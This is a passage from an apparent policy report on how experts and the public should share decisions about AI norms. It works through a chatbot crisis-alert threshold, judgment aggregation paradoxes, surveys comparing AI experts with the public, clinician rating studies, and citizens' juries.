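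Statisticians supply three of the numbers behind this result: how many users are in crisis, what share of them the detector catches, and what share of the others it flags by mistake. The public supplies the ratio, which reflects its values. An error in the statistics can change the decision as easily as a change in those values can. If only 500 of the million users were in crisis, a flagged user would have a 4.3 percent chance of being in crisis, and the chatbot should stay silent even at a ratio of 19.

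Clinicians also have something to contribute, because a missed crisis is only as bad as the harm that an alert would have prevented. Suppose people settled on a ratio of 19 believing that an alert always helps, and clinicians then found that it helps half the time and otherwise does nothing. The ratio falls to 9.5, the threshold rises to about 9.5 percent, and the chatbot should no longer send the alert. It is therefore safer to have the public judge how bad outcomes such as a suicide attempt or an exposed conversation are, and have clinicians estimate how often each mistake leads to each outcome.

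The 8.3 percent is also an average over users with very different chances of being in crisis. On the strict setting, the detector flags 600 people in crisis and 999 others, so a flagged user has a 37.5 percent chance of being in crisis. If the sensitive setting flags all of these users and 9,291 more, only 3.2 percent of the additional users are in crisis. The table shows the total harm from each policy, counting a needless alert as 1.

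| Policy | A miss is 9 times as bad | A miss is 19 times as bad | A miss is 40 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 9,000 | 19,000 | 40,000 |
| Strict setting | 4,599 | 8,599 | 16,999 |
| Sensitive setting | 10,890 | 11,890 | 13,990 |

At a ratio of 19, the sensitive setting is better than no alerts, but the strict setting is better still. The sensitive setting is best only when the ratio is above about 30, because it adds about 30 needless alerts for each additional person it identifies.

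People may well revise their ratio when they see figures like these, since few have ever had to put a number on it. Medical researchers sometimes infer the ratio from the level of risk at which a person would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, which implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A citizens' panel could give both a ratio and a risk threshold. Someone who says that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but who wants no alert below a 20 percent risk, has contradicted themselves and has to work out which answer they mean. But a person could keep adjusting the ratio until it gave the policy they had wanted all along, in which case the formula would have had no effect on their choice.

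The software will contain a ratio even if nobody asks the public for one. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50 percent, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls that threshold a convention without a clear principle behind it. An engineer who leaves it in place has decided how to weigh the two mistakes, probably without noticing.

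Experts can refuse to supply a missing value judgment. One exercise in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a student who has passed none of nine courses and asks an AI model whether to intervene to prevent the student from dropping out. The model is told how bad it would be to miss a dropout but not how bad it would be to intervene unnecessarily. The correct answer is to estimate the probability that the student will drop out, point out what is missing and make no decision. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) includes a similar refusal in its scheme for certifying AI systems. Testers cannot pass or fail a system until someone other than the developer has set an acceptable failure rate through public deliberation.

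### Value judgments inside the experts' numbers

The formula assumes that experts can produce their numbers without weighing the two mistakes themselves. Douglas gives good reasons to doubt this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely heavily on their count of liver tumors. Other pathologists later re-examined the slides twice and reached different counts. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

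A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless risks regulation that is too weak, while treating them all as cancerous risks needless expense for industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have been enough, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. The choice also affected policy, since Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count.

The figure of 900 out of 1,000 depends on the same kind of judgment. To measure how many crises the detector catches, somebody first has to label a sample of conversations as crises or not. Clinicians who dread missing a crisis may label the doubtful ones as crises. If the public then says that a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless alert, the calculation counts the worry about misses twice.

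Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error themselves, partly because the people who use their results never see most of the choices scientists make. A partial remedy for the alert norm is for clinicians to label doubtful conversations separately and for statisticians to calculate the result with those conversations counted either way. If the decision is the same, the labeling hardly mattered, and if it differs, the public can decide how to treat the doubtful cases. But nobody could do this for every choice. Douglas finds such choices in study design, data recording and interpretation, so experts would keep some influence over the trade-off under any formal arrangement.

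### Votes on connected questions

The analysis so far treats the public as one person with a single ratio. Real panels vote, and their votes on connected questions can contradict each other. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jean have to decide on the alert norm and agree to adopt it only if both alerts reduce harm and reducing harm outweighs confidentiality in this situation.

| | Alerts reduce harm | Reducing harm outweighs confidentiality here | Adopt the norm |
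|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Jean | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the group accepts both reasons for the norm and rejects the norm itself, a result called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

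Numerical estimates can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates are 106 thousand per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of 2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion.

In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List favors treating some questions differently from others. Ruth, Omar and Jean adopt the norm if the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, but reject it if the group votes only on the conclusion. Both procedures are consistent, so an organizer who picks one after learning how people will vote is effectively picking the result.

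List's distributed premise-based procedure divides the premises among different groups. Clinicians and statisticians would vote on whether alerts reduce harm, citizens would vote on whether that outweighs confidentiality, and the decision would follow from the two answers. The procedure is a formal version of the division of labor that Christiano proposes. Fewer people vote on each premise, which makes the group less reliable, but specialists may be right more often. List calculates that when 50 people who are each right 60 percent of the time split into two groups of 25, each specialist needs to be right only about 64 percent of the time to make up for the smaller numbers.

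The outcome can depend on who settles which premise. If Omar decides whether alerts reduce harm and Jean decides whether that outweighs confidentiality, the norm passes, although both oppose it. If they swap questions, it fails. If all the clinicians think like Omar and all the citizens think like Jean, the procedure adopts a norm that every participant opposes. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation*, by Dietrich and List, shows that, under plausible conditions, giving two or more groups the right to settle particular questions can conflict with respecting unanimous judgments.

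This result is less absurd than it looks, because the citizens oppose the norm over a factual disagreement with the clinicians, and the clinicians oppose it over a value judgment on which they have no special authority. If each group accepts the other's answer, both will support the norm. But if the citizens still don't believe the clinicians, adopting it would be hard to defend. An organizer should therefore tell each group what the other decided and ask again before anything takes effect.

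The premises are also less separate than they appear in the table. Whether reducing harm outweighs confidentiality depends on how much harm alerts prevent, so citizens need an estimate of that before they can sensibly answer yes or no. The threshold formula is better suited to this dependence because it uses amounts.

### How much it helps to add judges

The usual mathematical argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that each judge is more likely than not to find it, and that the judges' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If seven judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 96.7 percent of the time. If they are each right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right only 60.8 percent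 of the time, and it would take about 330 such judges to match the first group. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding more judges makes the majority less reliable.

A group can use the votes of both more and less reliable judges by weighting them. List gives the best weight for a vote as log(r/(1 − r)), where r is that person's chance of being right. One judge who is right 80 percent of the time should therefore count about as much as seven who are right 55 percent of the time.

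Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't secure it, because people who never influence each other may still rely on the same evidence or have learned the same methods. If a thousand clinicians all relied on one study, and studies of that kind misled most readers one time in ten, the majority would be right only about 90 percent of the time, and adding another thousand would not help. For the factual questions about alerts, a company would probably gain more from a second source of evidence, such as interviews with families who had received alerts, than from a larger panel with the same briefing.

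The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before the vote. "Do alerts reduce harm?" has one, but it is controversial whether "Does reducing harm outweigh confidentiality?" does. If it doesn't, a larger vote may be fairer or more representative but cannot be more accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the correct answer need not be a moral fact independent of human beings, since the theorem can also be applied to a standard that a society has already constructed. Even so, nobody has a list of correct answers to check whether ethicists are right 80 percent of the time and citizens 55 percent, so the formula for weighting votes gives no guidance on such questions. Some questions are also ambiguous, so a panel member might answer for themselves or try to guess what most users would accept. An ordinary survey can check that guess.

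### Testing preferences against ethical theories

Each of these models takes people's values as given. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, would test them first. They adapt a method of the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments through surveys and, where feasible, citizens' juries. A smaller group of policymakers, ethicists and other specialists, which may also include lay people, then tests these judgments against ethical theories and recommends a policy.

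The organizers first screen the data. They try to exclude answers that change with a question's wording or the respondent's mood, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. For instance, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women surveyed say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of women who receive the diagnosis do.

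Next, the smaller group asks how many serious ethical theories support each remaining preference. Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people said whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People preferred to save more lives over fewer. Both utilitarians, who want the most well-being overall, and contractualists, who ask what people would choose without knowing which position they would occupy, agree. People also preferred to spare women over men, but this conflicts with the theories, so policymakers should ignore it however many people share it. The theories differ on sparing the young. Utilitarians would support it, but a German government commission, whose approach Savulescu and colleagues describe as Kantian, prohibited any distinction by age.

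Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no rule for handling a preference that some theories support and others reject. Preferences about the alert threshold are probably of this kind. A utilitarian would add up the harms, much as the formula does, while a Kantian might object to exposing 9,990 people's conversations for the sake of 900 others. Savulescu and colleagues say that public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree about ethics, which would return much of this decision to the public. Their method seems better suited to removing prejudiced preferences, such as a wish to protect rich users' privacy more carefully than poor users'.

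The method also gives power to whoever decides which theories are serious. Savulescu and colleagues lean toward theories that moral philosophers respect over principles that are merely popular, though they want a balance between the two. Singapore already has a national program named after the approach, led by Savulescu and Sumytra Menon, with AI among its topics, according to a job notice posted by Bauer (2026).

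### Who has the last word

Most ways of combining the answers of experts and the public use one or more of five rules.

| Rule | How it could work for the alert norm | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Citizens state a ratio, and experts then set the threshold | Whoever goes last |
| Separate premises | Experts settle the facts, citizens settle the values, and the decision follows | No single group, but whoever chooses and assigns the premises has great influence |
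| Veto | Clinicians reject unsafe versions, and citizens choose among the rest | The citizens, within the clinicians' limits |
| Weighting | Everyone votes on the same question, but some votes count for more | The combined vote, so whoever sets the weights has great influence |
| Ratification | Experts draft the norm, and the public accepts or rejects it | The public, but only on the text that the experts offer |

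Collective reflective equilibrium takes input from the public early and from a smaller group, made up largely of experts, later. The resulting recommendation then goes into the ordinary democratic process, where elected politicians or voters can still reject it. An AI company that used the method would have to create that last stage, because it doesn't have to submit its norms to a legislature.

Ratification, a final yes-or-no vote by the public on a text, conveys little about what people want, though it looks like the most democratic of the five. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu similarly complain in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often fail to capture the reasons behind people's preferences. The drafters can also exploit their control over what is on the ballot. Suppose the public thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless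 alert, and the company lets it vote only on the sensitive setting, with no alerts at all if the vote fails. The public should accept, because the total harm is 11,890 instead of 19,000. The strict setting would have reduced it to 8,599, but that was not on the ballot. A vote between several drafts, at least one of them written by people outside the company, would make this harder.

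## Surveys and rating studies that compare experts with the public

Who answers which question matters mainly when experts and the public would answer differently. Surveys show that they agree about some aspects of AI and differ widely on others. But a difference doesn't establish which group is right, and sometimes both could be. Experts also disagree among themselves, at times so much that the answer depends on which experts a company asks.

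### Predictions about AI

The largest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. It reports on two surveys from the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. The adults came from a random sample, weighted to match the population. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the expert results represent only those who replied.

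| Share who | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
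| have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts and the public disagree widely about whether AI will turn out well, but they largely agree about who should control it. Majorities of both groups also worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much.

Experts and the public may both be right on some of the questions where they differ. When 76 percent of experts and 24 percent of the public expect AI to benefit them personally, they are making predictions about different lives, such as those of a well-paid AI researcher and a worried cashier. The question about jobs, however, has a single answer. The experts may know more about what AI will be able to do, or they may be too optimistic about a technology their careers depend on, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

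The experts are less optimistic than the public about some occupations. Sixty-two percent of them expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. About three-quarters of each group expect fewer cashiers, though both could be wrong. Finding out which group predicts better would require recording such forecasts and checking them against what happens.

The experts also differ by gender and workplace. Sixty-three percent of the men expect AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women, a gap about two-thirds as large as the one between experts and the public. Sixty percent of experts at universities have little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. A company that drew its advisers mainly from industry would therefore hear more reassuring opinions than one that drew them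 from universities.

Pew has since surveyed the public again and found little change. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, compared with 51 and 11 percent in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) describes another Pew survey in which 16 percent expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad, although almost half of adults had by then used a chatbot. The expert data are older. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still relied on the 2024 surveys.

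Pew's questions are too broad to test predictions about the trusted contact, such as whether users would confide less in a chatbot that might alert someone. Lay people know some things about this that AI researchers don't, because it concerns their own behavior, but they can still predict it wrongly. The surveys on Down syndrome that Savulescu and colleagues discuss show how far people's expectations can be from what they later do.

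### Which values come first

Answers to questions about aims can't be checked against later outcomes. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared groups on such questions a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labeling data for AI training) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 516, 607 and 140 left.

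Each participant picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. In the census-matched group, 76 percent picked safety, and more than 60 percent picked performance, privacy and accountability. The practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When asked about particular systems, they also tended to rate the values as less important.

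These results suggest that when a company chooses its aims, the people who build AI are a poor substitute for the people who use it. But Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted an unusual group.

The survey also asked which of two conflicting values a product team should put first. In all three groups, most people put safety before autonomy and before transparency. They disagreed most about performance and fairness, where the census-matched group split almost evenly and the practitioners leaned toward fairness. Politics seems to explain some of this disagreement. When the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds, liberals were still more likely to choose fairness, but practitioners no longer differed clearly from the public. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness.

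The answers also depended on the situation. Participants tended to put performance first for a system that diagnoses disease or recommends films, and fairness first for one that assesses loans or selects advertisements. An abstract ranking of values is therefore little help in deciding what a norm should require in a given case. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of AI practitioners, adds that such a survey reveals little about why people prefer one value to another. OpenAI's later survey about its Model Spec avoided some of the vagueness of abstract values by showing people concrete chatbot replies.

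None of the pairs set privacy against safety, which is the main conflict in the alert norm. Even if one had, the answers wouldn't have supplied the ratio that the threshold formula needs, because someone who puts safety first might think a miss is twice as bad as a needless alert, or 200 times as bad.

Iris Telehealth's *AI Mental Health Crisis Detection*, a survey of 1,000 Americans, comes closer to the example. If an AI system detected that somebody might be at risk of self-harm, 28 percent wanted it to first contact a family member or friend chosen in advance, and 27 percent preferred a phone call. In such an emergency, 73 percent wanted human providers to have the final say. Iris provides remote mental health care, so it has a commercial interest in that answer. The survey suggests that no single first step has majority support. But people who want the system to contact a friend or relative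 first would not necessarily accept 30 needless messages for each additional person identified.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The best-known clash between popular preferences and an expert body concerns driverless cars. The Moral Machine, on which Savulescu and colleagues tried their method, was an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used it to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the player chose between two outcomes, such as the death of three elderly pedestrians and the death of three passengers, one of them a boy. The scenarios differed in nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk.

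Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With the other factors averaged out, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. These preferences varied in strength between countries, but among players who gave personal details, dividing them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion never produced two groups with opposite preferences.

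A year earlier, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had published 20 rules for self-driving cars. A former constitutional judge chaired its 14 members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. No member served simply as an ordinary citizen. The commission agreed with the public that a car should protect people before animals, and it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. But its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that the German transport ministry adopted the ban.

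The business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explains the reason in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replies that human dignity is inviolable, so a car should not decide by personal characteristics. Because this is a claim about what nobody may do to another person, majority support for doing it does not refute the claim.

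Awad and colleagues give a different reason for considering public opinion. They argue that engineers and ethicists can't settle the matter alone, because even a solution that all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. They don't conclude that governments should do what the public prefers, but they think a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. On this argument, public preferences matter as evidence of how people will react, even if those preferences are mistaken.

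The game's other results provide the strongest argument against simply following the majority. Players also tended to spare women over men, executives over homeless people, and the fit over the overweight, though less strongly. Lazar and Klein (2018) call these preferences troubling. If popularity were enough to justify sparing the young, it would also justify sparing executives over homeless people. Accepting the first preference but rejecting the second requires another reason, such as that an old person has already had the years a child would lose.

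It is also doubtful that the public disagreed with the commission. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that players appeared to want lives treated unequally because the game made them choose who would die. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, most participants chose it. This seems a serious problem for any simple reading of the 40 million decisions, because a larger sample can't make up for a missing option. However, equal treatment is easy to endorse, and the option lets people avoid the dilemma.

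People's answers also depend on whether they are responding as citizens or as buyers. In earlier studies of nearly 2,000 people, described in Scientific American, participants thought a self-driving car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would have preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. What people endorse as citizens is probably the better guide for a norm that applies to everyone, though what they want as buyers still helps predict whether they will use the product.

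A survey about the trusted contact could easily repeat the game's mistake. If the only options were exposing a conversation and letting someone die, most people would presumably choose exposure. They might answer differently if the chatbot could also ask the user's permission first, or urge the user to call the friend themselves. So the people who write the options for a trade-off question need to know what is technically possible.

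### Whether training in ethics makes judgments steadier

Since the public's answers depend on the format of the question, a company might prefer to leave questions of value to people trained in ethics. Peter Singer's claim that such people should reach sound conclusions more often would support this. Two experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested part of the claim by examining whether training protects people from influences that should not affect their judgment.

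*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) compared how professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics judged pairs of moral scenarios presented in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it toward one person, or by pushing one person into its path. The order of such cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward.

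In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would be less biased if they answered less quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also tested framing, using a choice between two responses to a deadly disease, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. The wording and the order still affected philosophers as much as they did other academics, and the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues.

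These experiments are evidence against letting ethicists choose an alert threshold on the grounds that their moral intuitions are more stable. They are weaker evidence against using ethicists for the modest tasks that Holst and Molander describe, such as finding a conflict between two values, because the experiments didn't test those tasks. Even a perfectly stable judgment could be wrong, since a person can hold the same prejudice regardless of how cases are ordered or worded.

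Lay people's ratings of ethical advice don't settle the matter either. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings can help a company predict whose advice people will follow, but they measure how good the advice seems, and a fluent, considerate answer can seem better than it is.

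### How far clinicians agree about chatbots

Clinicians disagree about some chatbot replies despite sharing professional training and guidelines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to how ChatGPT responds to distressed users. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They also found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The comparison between models is probably more trustworthy than either model's absolute score, because a strict clinician will tend to be strict with both.

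HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, provides a much larger sample. Physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. The physicians said yes 77 percent of the time. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, though still far from perfectly.

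Psychiatrists in another study agreed with one another much less. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot replies for eight qualities on a five-point scale. Reliability ranged from 0.09 for whether the chatbot made its limits clear to 0.30 for active listening. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

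In the ratings on limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that a second psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. Both had understood the task, but their scores differed because they disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do.

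Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds, and that further training would only pressure some of them to give up a defensible view. Their evidence comes from three people, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians per conversation. Reliability was 0.77 on a similar scale that also corrects for chance, so it is not the same measure as OpenAI's 77 percent. All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75 percent of cases. The most common disagreement was between one clinician who saw best practice and another who saw a high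 potential for harm. Clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care, which is the aspect closest to the alert norm.

The Spring Health clinicians may have agreed more because they worked for the same employer, received feedback between rounds and used a form with 30 specific items. Another possible reason is that their scoring guide had already settled the question that divided the psychiatrists, since it treated a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as less than ideal. The high reliability therefore shows that clinicians can apply a given standard fairly consistently, but it is no evidence that the standard is right, because they might apply the opposite one just as consistently.

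That suggests somebody first has to decide openly whether a chatbot must keep reminding users that it is an AI, and clinicians can then measure how often it does. The measuring may not need clinicians. Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to a language model, and its ratings matched the clinicians' majority verdict with a reliability of 0.81. Trained lay people might do as well, but none of these studies had lay people grade the same replies, so they cannot show how much clinical training adds.

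### What disagreement reveals about wording

The HealthBench judgments are also relevant to drafting because they show where readers of the same written criterion disagree. Individual strictness explained little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that called for more of a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement, but this accounted for about 1 percent of the variation.

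Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed in 13.4 percent of cases where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. Still, missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

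These findings suggest that rewording a phrase such as "seems to be at risk" may help less than stating what the chatbot should find out before it acts. A rule could require it to ask when an attempt the user mentions happened and whether the user still feels safe with the trusted contact. Clinicians know which of these answers matter for judging the danger, while people who have been in the user's position may know which questions would make them close the chat.

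## What happens when experts brief citizens' panels

In a mini-public, experts and lay people meet, whereas surveys and rating studies record their views separately. The lay members learn much of what they know about the topic from people the organizers have invited. Few members of a panel on the trusted contact would know how often detection software makes mistakes or what happens after a worried friend gets a message, so whoever briefs them could easily shape what they recommend.

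Experts and organizers can influence a panel at several stages. Whoever writes the question can take part of the answer for granted, as in "How should a chatbot alert a contact?", which assumes that it should alert someone. Whoever picks the witnesses may choose three psychiatrists and nobody who has received a needless alert. When witnesses answer questions in the room, a confident manner may count for more than a good argument. Finally, a lawyer who writes up the panel's wishes can change the norm by replacing "may alert" with "should alert".

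### How far witnesses move opinion

Three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, show in unusual detail when people change their minds. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first, five witnesses gave short talks and took questions. One provided neutral background, two argued for wind energy and two argued against it. On the second, the jurors discussed the issue and agreed on principles for deciding about wind farms. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, report how the 47 jurors answered the same questions at the start and end of each day. The table gives their average opinion of wind power, from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

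| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | Start of second day | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm nearby) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (wind farm operating) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| All jurors | 2.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

About four-fifths of the overall drop came on the day the witnesses spoke. Opinions of local wind farms and of wind farm planning also fell most on that day. The sample is small, and the first-day changes are at best marginally significant in the regression that pools the three juries. However, an earlier study of an Australian jury found the same pattern.

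The witnesses were evenly matched, yet opinion moved mostly one way, and much further in Helensburgh than elsewhere. The three juries heard nearly the same witnesses, so the difference probably has more to do with the jurors. The Helensburgh jury was unbalanced. Most of the recruits who failed to turn up had been moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one juror who favored wind farms reported feeling like "the only one."

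The witnesses were not the only possible cause of the first day's changes, either. Jurors also talked to one another that day, and they knew they would have to defend their views later, which Thompson and colleagues think gave them a reason to listen. In an Irish mini-public in 2011, people who received the same information packs but did not join the discussions changed their opinions less than the participants did.

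Nesta, a British research foundation, ran a cleaner test in 36 workshops on AI in public services, with 280 participants. All of them watched nine short videos, which Nesta had made with experts and had sent for independent checks of balance and accuracy. In half the workshops, chosen at random, participants also questioned an AI expert. According to *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*, ratings on statements about trust in public-sector AI, knowledge of it and comfort with it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with or without the expert.

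Experts may still have had considerable influence, because they had helped to make the videos that everybody saw. Organizers have at least as much reason to worry about who writes the script for such videos as about a charismatic witness. Nesta also notes that it tested one expert on one topic and did not measure whether the live session left people better informed.

An online panel in Finland in March 2021 tested whether the order in which people hear experts affects their opinions. Its 70 members discussed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Half questioned a law professor and a sociologist on the first day and two health experts on the second, while the other half heard the same experts in reverse order. After the first day, the group that started with the health experts leaned more toward binding restrictions over recommendations, but this shift disappeared once they had heard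 the law professor and the sociologist. The order made no lasting difference to either group, though a panel this small could miss a modest effect. The reversal is still a good reason to let people hear both sides before asking for their verdict.

### Who chooses the witnesses

In Scotland, a board that included both advocates and opponents of wind farms chose the witnesses. This is a sensible safeguard, but *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes how hard it was to carry out. The organizers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, all of them men. One was a board member who stepped in because nobody else could be found. The board had decided not to invite anyone to speak from personal experience of living near a wind farm, although at least half of the witnesses later said such testimony would have helped.

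Jurors found the neutral witness's talk helpful, but they and other witnesses doubted that he was neutral, and one person complained that there was "nobody to cross-examine him." Opposing witnesses have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but the witnesses disliked that format, mostly because a complex issue has more than two sides. For example, a debate for and against the trusted contact might never cover the option of a chatbot that asks the user's permission first.

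Four of the seven witnesses also doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available, and one felt he had to "dumb down" his material. Roberts and colleagues think this attitude gets in the way of an exchange in which experts also learn from the jurors. Several witnesses were surprised by how demanding the questions were, so they had probably underestimated the jurors.

Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of selecting witnesses by how much say the participants have. Recommendations from the body that commissioned the panel rank lowest, and letting participants decide whom to approach ranks highest. But participants who are new to a topic may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick witnesses who already agree with them.

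In 2016, two Australian juries on the nuclear industry compromised by choosing their witnesses from a list. The first, with 50 members, chose from 85 people who had made submissions to a public inquiry. The second, with 350 members, chose from 200 candidates. A group of stakeholders had suggested 160 of them, and the jurors had added the other 40. A long list that jurors can extend seems the best of these methods. A panel on the alert norm might begin with clinicians and statisticians, realize that it knows nothing about users who fear their own families, and ask for somebody who does. But this takes time, and the Australian juries lasted four days and five and a half days.

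Organizers can also check what witnesses plan to say. The Scottish organizers asked to see the slides in advance, but none of the witnesses sent them. Three witnesses later said someone should have screened the evidence, though a screener would gain influence of their own. Publishing recordings of the sessions, as some other panels' organizers did, seems safer because anyone can then point out an error.

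### When experts help to write the proposals

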